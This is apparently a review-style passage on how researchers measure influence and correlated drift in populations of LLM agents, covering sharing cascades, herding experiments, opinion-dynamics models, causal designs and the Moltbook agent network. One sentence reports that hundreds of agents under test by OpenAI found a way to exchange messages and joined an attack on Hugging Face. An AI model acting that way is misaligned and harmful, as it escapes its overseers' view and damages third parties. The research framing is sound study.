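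Replaying a log requires contexts that already exist. To predict what a new group will do, a researcher needs a response function that depends on a manageable summary of the context. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measures one for agents deciding whether to share a social media post. The function, f(m, k), is the probability that an agent shares the post when m of the k accounts it follows have already shared it.

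The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The prompt described a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed one of four posts about migration, policing or gun rights, and gave the values of m and k. The agent answered yes or no. Baumann and Starnini queried the agent 200 times for each combination of m, k and post, which gives a standard error of at most 0.035. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, using about two million queries per post.

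The test of the predictions used a network of 1,000 agents, some of them chosen at random to share the post first. In each round, agents with more sharing contacts than before decided whether to share too. Sharing was permanent, but an agent that declined was asked again if more of its contacts shared. The process ended when a round produced no new shares.

Being asked repeatedly gives an agent several chances to share. Its probability of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

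F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

An agent with three contacts might, if it has not already shared, share with probability 0.2 after the first contact shares, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. F, the probability that the agent has shared by a given point, is then 0.2 after the first contact, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after the second and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.96 after the third.

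Baumann and Starnini then predicted the cascades in two ways. They replaced each model call with a random draw from f in simulations, and they used a theory that needs no simulation. In the theory, q is the chance that following a random link leads to an agent that has shared, and ρ₀ is the share of agents that start the cascade:

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k w_k A(k, q)

Here w_k is the chance that the link leads to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is that agent's average F if each of its other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. In the three-contact example, A is 0.2 × 2q(1 − q) + 0.6q². If 10 per cent of agents start the cascade, the smallest solution is q = 0.164. Averaging F over all three contacts then puts the final proportion of agents that have shared at about 20 per cent.

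The full model populations ran 100 cascades at each of up to 12 starting shares, on two random networks and one with highly connected hubs. Both methods predicted the results closely, including the starting share at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network. This agreement is expected, because the agents had no memory and the prompts differed only in the post, m and k. The stronger finding is that the predictions failed badly when the summary left out the number of contacts.

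### Why the fraction is not enough

A simple rule would depend only on m/k, the fraction of contacts sharing a post, so an agent would respond the same way to 2 out of 10 as to 20 out of 100. In the experiment, an agent's probability of sharing was at most 0.01 when it saw 2 out of 10 contacts sharing, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when it saw 20 out of 100.

Counting the contacts that share doesn't solve the problem either. For the four posts, the table gives the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share.

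| Accounts followed | Fraction that must have shared | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | 6–7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | 9–15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | 12–18 |

As the number of contacts grows, the required fraction falls while the required number rises. Baumann and Starnini relate this to De Marzo and colleagues' finding that the strength of majority-following depends on group size.

To see how much this matters, they averaged the response over all values of k that occurred in a network, so that it depended only on the fraction. On the network with hubs, the averaged response predicted that a post would spread widely if 1 per cent of agents or fewer started the cascade, compared with between 4 and 13 per cent for the full response. The average gave every value of k equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94 per cent of it, although they were only 11 per cent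 of the population.

Better weighting reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Across all posts and networks, the equal-weight version missed the final share by an average of 14 percentage points. Weighting each k by the number of agents that had it reduced the average error to 9 points, and weighting each k by how often a random link led to an agent with that k reduced it to 7.6.

The simplified prediction can also underestimate sharing. An agent with three contacts shared the gun-rights post 82 per cent of the time after one contact had shared it, but the fraction-only response on the sparsest network gave 45 per cent, so the simplified prediction missed a large cascade there. A fixed correction for the shape of the network wouldn't work, because the size and direction of the error also depend on the post.

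Two posts spread slightly earlier in the model populations than predicted from f, most noticeably the one about defunding the police. On both random networks, the results for that post were closer to the fraction-only prediction. Baumann and Starnini don't explain the gap, which is puzzling because the prompt contained only the post, m and k. Sampling error in f could explain it, because every simulation reused the same estimates and small errors have large effects near a tipping point. Replaying the prompts from those runs would show whether the agents' probabilities differed from the measured ones.

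The experiment used one small model, one prompt and four posts, so the measured values may not apply to other models, prompts or posts. The formula for F would also fail for agents with memory, because their successive decisions would not be independent. The number of queries grows with the square of the largest k, and longer summaries would require even more queries.

### From one agent to a network

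A correct response function can still give a wrong prediction if the researcher combines the agents' responses badly. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the response tables that Flint and colleagues had measured for the naming game to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on different networks. They assumed that an agent's response to its memory didn't depend on its position in the network. This assumption is more reasonable here than in the sharing experiment, because the agents remember the words from their last five meetings and the prompts don't tell them how many contacts they have.

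The response tables were the same on every network, but the outcomes sometimes differed. With GPT-4o's table and 1,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, "he" won in 71 per cent of runs, and in 100 per cent with 100,000 agents.

With Llama's table, populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed contacts. When Passaro and colleagues kept four contacts per agent but reshuffled the links before every meeting, agreement disappeared. It had depended on agents repeatedly meeting the same neighbours, which made their memories correlated. A calculation that treats neighbours as independent misses this effect even if every individual response is right.

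The share of agents that always promote one word is also not enough to predict whether they will overturn an established word, because their position in the network matters. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share needed was about 3 per cent when those agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts.

A researcher can also estimate a response from past conversations. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a version of the Ising model, a physical model in which neighbouring magnets tend to align, to changes in agents' opinions. The fitted model predicted group behaviour on questions and kinds of network not used in the fitting. On questions with a right answer, agents that had it influenced others more than agents that had a wrong one. Counting only how many contacts agree would miss that difference.

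### A procedure for researchers

1. Choose a yes-or-no behaviour and a measure of joint movement before looking at the results. One option is the correlation between agents' changes in probability over many weeks.

2. Log every model call in full, including the system prompt, retrieved notes, tool results, model version, sampling settings and seed. Send a fixed set of test prompts each day to detect changes to the model.

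3. Give each logged context to at least 20 fresh copies, with separate seeds and no access to saved memory. Supply the logged tool results instead of calling the tools again.

4. Compare the original answers with the replays. If they differ, look for a missing input or a changed model, and correct the probabilities before going further.

5. Multiply the residuals of agents that answered at about the same time, and average the products over many trials. If the average is clearly above or below zero, change the seeds, memory and servers one at a time to find the link.

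6. Choose a short summary of the context and measure the response to each part of it separately. Then test contexts that have the same summary but different wording. If the answers differ, the summary is too short.

7. Use the measured responses to simulate 1,000 replicate worlds with the real starting points, contacts and outside events. The range of joint movement across these worlds is what the summary predicts. Responses that favour no option give the neutral-drift baseline.

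8. Compare this range with real runs that played no part in measuring the responses. If the real movement falls outside the range but the replay and residual tests passed, check whether the simulation preserves lasting contacts between agents. Then add one variable at a time to the summary, such as the agent's persona or its history, as Baumann and Starnini suggest, until the simulated and real movements agree.

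## How can influence be told apart from a common cause?

If a simulation built from measured responses matches the real movement, the agents' contexts probably explain that movement. But the match doesn't show how much of it came from the agents' own messages and how much from material each agent received separately. Social scientists have long had this problem when studying people, because they usually have only a record of who knew whom and what each person did.

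### Two obstacles in observational data

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski named one obstacle the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image move together, and an observer who doesn't understand mirrors can't tell which one moves the other. It is similarly hard to tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members, because the average is calculated from what those members do.

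Take teams of coding agents, where y is the number of checks an agent runs before it submits code and x is the number of lines in its notes that urge caution. The team averages are ȳ and x̄. Suppose an agent's expected behaviour is

y = bȳ + cx̄ + dx

where b is its response to its teammates' behaviour, c its response to their notes and d its response to its own notes. Averaging over the team gives ȳ = (c + d)x̄ / (1 − b), and putting this back into the equation gives

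y = [(c + bd) / (1 − b)] · x̄ + dx

A researcher can determine d and the whole coefficient of x̄ from the data, but not b and c separately. If d is 1, the coefficient is 1 when b = 0.5 and c = 0, and also when b = 0 and c = 1. Agents that imitate each other's checks therefore produce the same data as agents that ignore the checks and respond only to the notes. An unrecorded instruction to the whole team would be another possible explanation. Timing data can sometimes separate the explanations, but only if the researcher already knows how quickly and in what form agents respond.

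Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas described another obstacle in 2011. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. If a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do later, friends will change in similar ways without influencing each other.

For example, agents on a social platform might mostly follow agents with a similar writing style, and so follow agents that run on the same model. If the provider updates that model and its posts become shorter, agents will shorten their posts when the agents they follow do. If the update takes several weeks to reach everyone, some agents will change just after those they follow, so even the timing will suggest influence. Adjusting for past similarity removes the problem only if the similarity measure captures the hidden trait, which here is the underlying model. Shalizi and Thomas also showed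 that influence can be mistaken for the effect of a trait. When similar people are connected and copy each other at random, a trait with no effect on behaviour can become correlated with it.

### Rerunning the agents

Researchers can avoid both obstacles with language models by starting many copies of an agent from the same state and choosing what each copy reads. If they choose at random, what an agent reads is unrelated to its hidden traits or its other instructions.

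In the earlier discussion thread example, a researcher could replace the first agent's answer with a randomly chosen yes or no. On either kind of thread, the second agent would then say yes 25 percentage points more often after a yes than after a no. This difference measures influence, because the thread didn't affect which answer was chosen. Vaid's planted records of accepted shortcuts worked the same way.

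Planting a message shows how one agent responds to it. In a population, later agents read that response, so a small effect can grow or die out. To study this, researchers need whole populations, including some whose members have no contact with one another.

### Songs, worlds and an independent baseline

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted this experiment to 13 language models.

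Agents chose from a list of 48 new AI-generated songs, each with a title and lyrics but no audio. Every agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It first chose four titles, then read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each song. Agents acted once, in sequence, and exchanged no messages.

For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate worlds:

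- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and nothing about other agents' choices.
- In eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents each also saw how many recommendations every song had received so far in their world.
- In eight strong-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw the counts, and the most recommended songs came first in the list.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. All the worlds started with counts of zero.

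The results depend on two measures. If p_w(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in world w, and p_ind(i) is its share in the independent world, the divergence of world w is

D_w = Σᵢ p_w(i) · ln[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)]

This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here between sets of song shares. Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's count before calculating it, so that no song had a share of zero. The other measure, unpredictability, compares the influence worlds with each other by taking the absolute difference between a song's shares in two worlds and averaging it over all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of the eight worlds.

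An example with two songs shows why both measures are necessary. In the independent world, each song gets half the recommendations. In every influence world, one song gets 90 per cent, so the divergence is 0.37. If the same song wins in all eight worlds, unpredictability is zero, and the counts have moved every world in the same direction, as selection would. If each song wins in four worlds, the divergence is still 0.37, but unpredictability is 0.46. The model and the songs are the same in every world, so the different winners must result from the history that built up in each world.

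Only the prompts in the influence worlds mention recommendation counts, so some of the divergence from the independent baseline could come from the mere mention of popularity. Comparing the worlds within an influence condition avoids this problem, because all eight use the same wording.

### What the counts did

Under both kinds of influence, every model diverged significantly from its independent world and was more unpredictable than under independent choice. Under strong influence, unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models. Multiplying this by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that went to different songs in two worlds running on the same model, which was 57 per cent on average. For two random halves of the independent world, the share was 7 per cent.

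The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong. Models that reason before answering were less affected. Non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far as reasoning models under strong influence, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times that level. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

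Models with higher scores on a general capability index also diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. But the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11, so 13 models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning.

The first few agents in each world had a large effect on the outcome. The table gives the correlation between songs' later popularity under strong influence and the choices of the first 30 agents, and the correlation between their overall popularity and their popularity in the independent world.

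| Population | Match with first 30 | Match with independent world |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Gemma's first 30 agents almost completely determined which songs the other 690 recommended, as early draws do in a Pólya urn. Under weak influence, by contrast, people's later choices matched the independent world (0.74) much better than they matched the first 30 participants (0.32).

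Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by comparing song rankings from the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero under strong influence. The worlds stopped after 720 agents, so correction might occur over a longer run.

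The comparison with people is rough because the Music Lab participants listened to different songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. People also clicked more on songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most models showed little preference for position. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore be a response to position, which would make the real gap between models and people larger. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first to separate the effect of position from that of the counts.

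The main pattern held under two changes to the experiment. Lowering the sampling temperature (how randomly a model chooses words) from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce divergence among non-reasoning models. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of 4 reduced the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201.

### Many voices or many messages?

The song counts combine the number of agents that liked a song with how prominently later agents saw it. Similarly, if four accounts promote the same opinion and each posts once a day, they produce four times as many messages as one account, so a larger effect could come from the extra messages rather than the number of accounts. Matched exposure rules out this explanation by showing readers the same number of messages in both conditions.

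Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, used matched exposure in a simulated social network. Twelve agents with different personas posted about a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, and voted on each other's posts. From the second of six rounds onward, each agent saw five posts from the previous round. In the two attack conditions, one of the five came from an account that always argued for the same side. A single account wrote all these posts in one condition, while in the other, four accounts wrote them and the software rotated them among readers. Both conditions delivered 60 of these posts per trial, one to each of the 12 agents in each of five rounds.

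The experiment had 448 trials with seven small open-weight models, and the researchers fixed their analysis before seeing the results. In the main group of four models, four accounts moved the agents 0.057 points further than one account did, on a scale from −3 to +3 (95 per cent interval −0.009 to 0.125). In three larger models, four accounts moved them 0.040 points less than one did (95 per cent interval −0.113 to 0.035). Four accounts therefore had no reliable advantage over one, and the intervals are consistent with only a small average advantage.

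The four accounts also worded their arguments differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of accounts. Real campaigns can use many accounts to reach more readers, but the experiment's design prevented this.

Two other conditions had no attackers. Agents saw only the topic in one and the previous round's five most-liked posts in the other. This feed made the wording of the agents' final posts more alike. The cosine similarity of their words, with common words counting for less, was 0.008 higher with the feed in the main group and 0.011 higher in the larger models. The increase was small but appeared for all four topics in both groups of models. More similar wording didn't mean that the agents reached the same opinion. Among agents that started on the opposing side, the share that stayed there fell by 3.9 points in the main group, mostly because of one Qwen model,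 and the result for the larger models was inconclusive.

The feed combined influence with a common cause, because the agents wrote the posts but also read much the same selection of them. Usman and Williamson recommend adding an unranked feed to isolate the effect of ranking. A further condition could show agents the feed from a different trial. They would still read other agents' posts, but nothing they wrote could affect what they read later. If agents converged more when reading their own group's feed, the difference would come from the loop between writing and reading.

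### Movement towards an opinion the model already has

Two agents can also move closer together in conversation without affecting each other, if the model has a default opinion to which both return. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these effects by fitting equations to conversations between pairs of agents. In simplified form, agent i's opinion xᵢ changes in one round by

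Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ)

where xⱼ is its partner's opinion and b is the model's default opinion on the topic. The strength of interaction is α, and β is the strength of the pull towards the default.

If two agents start at +2 and −2 on a five-point scale and α is 0.25 with no pull to a default, they move to +1 and −1. If α is zero, β is 0.5 and the default is +1, they move to +1.5 and −0.5. The gap halves in both cases, but only the pull towards a default moves the average.

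If the default is 0 instead, the agents move to +1 and −1 under either explanation, so this pair of starting opinions can't distinguish the two explanations. Starting both agents at +2 can, because interaction would leave them there, since they already agree, while the default would pull both down to +1. Brockers and colleagues therefore used every combination of five starting opinions for the two agents.

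They also allowed for two other biases. Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with any statement, which they identified by asking each question in a positive and a negative form. An agent that really prefers pizza should agree that pizza is better than sushi and disagree that it is not better. Anchoring bias pulls the second speaker towards the first speaker's opening position. All the effects could fade from round to round.

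The experiment covered 12 topics and six models, including GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. For most models, the default opinion had the largest effect, followed by interaction. Opinions mostly settled after one or two rounds. The fitted defaults largely matched what the models said when asked alone, which supports interpreting them as the models' default opinions. Training Mixtral on opinionated messages about climate change also shifted its default towards those opinions.

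The equation may still classify some influence as bias. If one side of a question has better arguments, the agent on the other side may change its position in response to them, while its partner keeps its own. Over many conversations, this would look like a pull towards a default position. A control in which an agent keeps writing about the topic without a partner would show how much of the pull requires conversation.

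Larger groups show a similar pattern. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted several standard models of opinion change to networks of agents. The most useful component was a pull towards a single opinion shared by all the agents, although the best fits also included some effect from neighbours. This pull may include effects of the prompt and of how the researchers measured opinions.

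In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of agents running on four of the eight models reliably came to agree on false claims, however the researchers connected the agents. Making 10 per cent of agents refuse to change their opinions moved the final average opinion by at most 0.15, but for a small Qwen model it cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 90.7 to 16.7 per cent. The stubborn agents therefore influenced whether the others agreed but had little effect on the average. In the naming game, by contrast, a large enough minority could make the whole group switch, perhaps because the models had weaker preferences between letters than between claims about the world.

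A simpler set-up makes it easier to separate bias from influence. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts identical agents on a square grid, where each answers yes or no after seeing its four neighbours' answers. The log-odds of yes can be modelled as h + Js, where h is the bias, J is the influence of each neighbour, and s is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no. If an agent says yes 95 per cent of the time when all its neighbours do, and 40 per cent when none do, h is 1.27 and J is 0.42. With its neighbours evenly split, it would say yes 78 per cent of the time because of the bias alone.

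### Homophily as a setting

In a simulation, the researcher can set the level of homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, built networks with five levels of homophily and gave every agent a starting opinion from 0 to 6. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. In each debate, an agent could accept its opponent's argument and move one step closer to the opponent's opinion, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

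Opinions converged more easily when agents with different views were connected, and separate camps could persist when agents were connected mostly to others who shared their views. The two language models also behaved differently on comparable networks. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) argues that several models must be compared like this, under one protocol, before a result can be attributed to a model rather than to the experimental setting.

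Cau and colleagues set the opinions and connections in advance, so a hidden trait could not determine which agents met. But they generated only one network for each level of homophily, so some differences between levels may come from the particular networks rather than homophily. They also posed the question only as a claim that the ship is the same, so an agent that tends to agree with any statement would look like one that holds this view.

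### Agents that choose whom to follow

On a real platform, agents make their own connections. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents. Their data covered about 32,000 agents and seven million posts between April 2023 and May 2024. They measured the similarity between agents by comparing the average embedding of each agent's posts.

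Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to random agents outside it. To see whether this similarity came before the connections, Hashemi and Macy looked at how similar agents were at the moment one followed another. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents, so homophily explains at least part of the similarity.

Hashemi and Macy measured how similarity between connected agents changed with the length of the connection. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no initial backstory, so similar backstories can't be the whole explanation. Hashemi and Macy describe the growth as consistent with social influence.

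Other processes could produce the same growth in similarity. Agents could search the web and read trending posts, so connected agents with similar interests may have responded to the same outside material. Agents could also unfollow each other. If dissimilar pairs separated sooner, the pairs still connected after a year would be more similar on average even if no agent had changed.

The measure may add to the growth in similarity if each average includes all of an agent's posts to date. Suppose every post's embedding has a part common to all the agents, with a squared length of 1, and a random part with a squared length of 9. After ten posts each, two agents' averages have a similarity of about 0.53. After 100 posts each, the random parts have largely cancelled out and the similarity is about 0.92, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Comparing connected agents with unconnected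 agents that had posted equally often would show how much of the growth remains after accounting for this effect.

Hashemi and Macy also found that agents' posts became less like their backstories over time, which they attribute to interaction. But an agent working alone can also drift from its initial instructions as its context grows, so testing this explanation requires a comparison with solo agents.

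### What synergy can and cannot show

A different approach looks for patterns that no agent carries alone. The method, called partial information decomposition, starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents' actions X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, it splits the information into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Unique₁ + Unique₂ + Redundant + Synergistic

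Unique information about an outcome is available from only one agent, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together. If two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, either pick alone carries no information about whether they match, but the two together determine it, so all of the information is synergistic.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this to a guessing game. Ten agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, and their choices had to add up to a hidden target. They could not communicate, and after each round they all read the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". If every agent reacts identically, the total tends to swing back and forth past the target, so the group succeeds only if some agents react differently from others.

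One test measured how much information about a pair's next guesses came only from their two current guesses together. Another compared how well the group's present error predicted its next error with how well the individual guesses did:

S = I(V_t; V_(t+1)) − Σₖ I(X_(k,t); V_(t+1))

Here V is the group's error and X_k is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. A positive S indicates synergy, although a lot of redundant information can make S negative even when synergy is present.

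Small samples inflate these measures, so Riedl compared them with shuffled data. The row shuffle exchanges guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the round's total but removes any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low. The paper gives two descriptions of the column shuffle. According to the main text, it keeps each agent's own pattern over time but breaks the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds for all the agents together, so guesses from the same round stay aligned. A result that exceeds those from the appendix version shows that the order of rounds matters, but not necessarily that the agents coordinated. In a separate control, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of simple agents that mechanically halve the range after each piece of feedback.

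With GPT-4.1, about 32 per cent of groups showed significant synergy in the test on pairs. Only 3.5 per cent did in the test on group error, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, although a combined test across groups was highly significant. The findings also depended on the control. In one analysis, only groups prompted to think about what others might do passed the comparison with the mechanical agents, but they clearly failed when Riedl removed only steady trends over time. Their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

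Synergy doesn't show that agents communicated. A common source could give one agent a random bit and the other either the same bit or the opposite one, depending on a secret Y. Neither bit alone reveals anything about Y, but the two together reveal it exactly, even though the agents never had contact. In Riedl's game, the feedback linked the agents because each guess affected the message they all read. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness, since it can arise in very simple systems.

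Influence doesn't require synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts provide only redundant information. Redundancy therefore arises both when one agent copies another and when two agents follow the same prompt. Correlated drift towards the same behaviour is mostly redundant, so measuring synergy can't show what caused it. Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting synergy from identifying its cause, which requires changing the system, as Riedl did by randomly assigning prompts.

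### Designs compared

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking similarity when agents connect | Contact as the source of all their likeness | Later shared causes and the loss of dissimilar connections |
| Planting a randomly chosen message | Shared causes of the message and the response | Whether the effect grows or fades in a population |
| Independent baseline | The model and task as the whole explanation | Whether merely mentioning other agents changes behaviour |
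| Replicate worlds | Shared preferences as the cause of differences between worlds | Influence that moves every world the same way |
| Matched exposure | The number of messages as the cause of a difference | Effects of wording, and of reaching more readers |
| Varied starting opinions with a fitted equation | A default opinion that looks like influence | Good arguments that look like a default opinion |
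| Networks set by the researcher | Hidden traits that decide who connects | Quirks of a particular network or question |
| Information decomposition with shuffled controls | Chance patterns, and others that survive the shuffle | Whether the agents had any contact |

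## Have deployed agents drifted together?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely plant messages or rerun a population of agents, so they rely on the records the agents leave. Two cases from 2026 left very large records. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, over 100,000 agents with different owners wrote more than a million posts in about six weeks. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

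### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents write posts, comment, vote and join topic communities, while people can only watch. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an owner enrols an agent by adding Moltbook to OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs the agent on the owner's computer. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it.

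All three channels for correlated drift are therefore present. The checklist is a shared prompt, the votes are feedback from a shared audience, and the posts are a shared conversation. The mix of models is unknown because only 1.5 per cent of agents name their model in their profile.

### When the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. They used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes, then compared activity before and after each one, usually over seven days. A January limit on comments had no visible effect. The table shows the other five changes.

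| Date | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts that received a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on a new agent's first day | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
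| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post appears, and looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change behaviour immediately, while agents ignore softer guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. But every agent received each new file, so there was no control group, and other events may explain some of the largest effects.

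The limits on new agents allowed three posts and 20 comments on the first day. Actions other than posting fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below what the limits allowed, while posts stayed at 3.6, slightly above the limit. A different kind of agent may have been joining. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that on 9 February, the day after the limits began, 96 per cent of all posts were coded messages for trading a cryptocurrency token. Accounts created to send these messages would have little reason to comment.

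The evidence from the ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 per cent, but their share of the main community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Other posts there must therefore have fallen by about 79 per cent, so something other than the ban probably caused most of the decline in cryptocurrency posts.

The March checklist doesn't fit the distinction between hard and soft instructions very well. It advised agents not to post just because time had passed, and posting halved. It also made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the original author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The data cover only four days after this change, so slower effects may be missing.

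Activity totals can also change without any agent changing its behaviour. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7 per cent had stopped acting more than two days before data collection ended, so most of the agents active in March had not been active in early February. Measuring correlated drift would require following the same agents through each change. Moltbook could do this by sending a new checklist to a random half of its agents for a week and comparing the two halves.

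### Did their posts converge?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, did follow individual agents. They took those with at least ten posts, split each agent's posts into an early and a late half, and averaged the sentence embeddings in each half to get c_early and c_late. Agent a's drift in content is

d_a = c_late − c_early

They measured its size by the cosine distance between the two averages. To find out whether agents moved in the same direction, they calculated the cosine between each d_a and the average d_a over all agents. They also checked whether agents' posts became more similar to the average of all posts on the platform.

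The drift was generally modest. The cosines clustered around zero, so there was no strong common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it. The last two findings are separate, because a population could move together while every agent stayed the same distance from the average.

Agents that posted more appeared to drift less, but this may be because averaging over more posts cancels more of the random variation between them. In the earlier Chirper.ai example, the lasting part of each post's embedding had a squared length of 1 and the random part had a squared length of 9. With those values, an agent that had not changed would show a distance of about 0.64 between the two halves of its posts if it had ten posts, but only 0.08 if it had 200.

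The same noise can hide a common direction. If every agent's content shifted in the same direction by a fifth of the length of the lasting part, the expected cosine would be about 0.10 for an agent with ten posts and 0.43 for one with 200. Testing the most active agents separately would therefore show more clearly whether they share a direction.

Li and colleagues also found that the average content of a day's posts settled quickly, while individual posts remained varied. This is hard to reconcile with the large number of token messages. If 96 per cent of a day's posts follow the same format, two posts chosen at random will both follow it 92 per cent of the time, so the average similarity between posts should be high. Li and colleagues' data may have contained few of these messages.

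The three studies are compatible if the shared instructions mainly affected how often agents acted, since Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote about. The agents also had a lot in common from the start. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 per cent of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and that AI or technology was the most common topic in 80 per cent of the communities they analysed, including one named "philosophy". The agents' helpful tone and uniform vocabulary persisted through all six instruction changes.

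### Did upvotes change what agents wrote?

Feng and colleagues studied 148,335 agents over Moltbook's first month and compared each agent's behaviour before and after its most upvoted post. Agents with the most karma, a running score based on votes, made about 60 per cent of their posts after their most upvoted one. For agents with mid-level karma, the share was about 35 per cent.

The baseline for these shares is what they would be if an agent's peak were equally likely to be any of its n posts. The average share after the peak would then be (n − 1)/2n, which is 33 per cent for three posts and 45 per cent for ten. Agents with three or four posts would therefore show the 35 per cent even if upvotes had no effect. The 60 per cent is above this baseline, but early posts may have had less competition for attention, in which case an agent that joined early and kept posting would have an early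 peak with many posts after it.

The content of posts also changed. For 9,214 agents with a written persona, the average similarity between posts and persona fell from 0.345 before the peak to 0.256 after it, and 71 per cent of agents moved away from their persona. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the upvotes. But a separate analysis of posts and comments, which did not consider upvotes, also found that similarity declined over agents' first seven days, from 0.509 to 0.476. Token messages could also explain some of the decline. They made up 57 per cent of all posts in the data, and an agent that began sending them after its peak would appear to abandon its persona. Splitting each agent's posts at a random point instead of the peak would show how much of the decline occurs regardless of the peak.

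The personas had little influence to begin with. Feng and colleagues set a threshold that 5 per cent of randomly matched pairs of personas and messages would exceed, and only 5.8 per cent of the agents' actual posts exceeded it.

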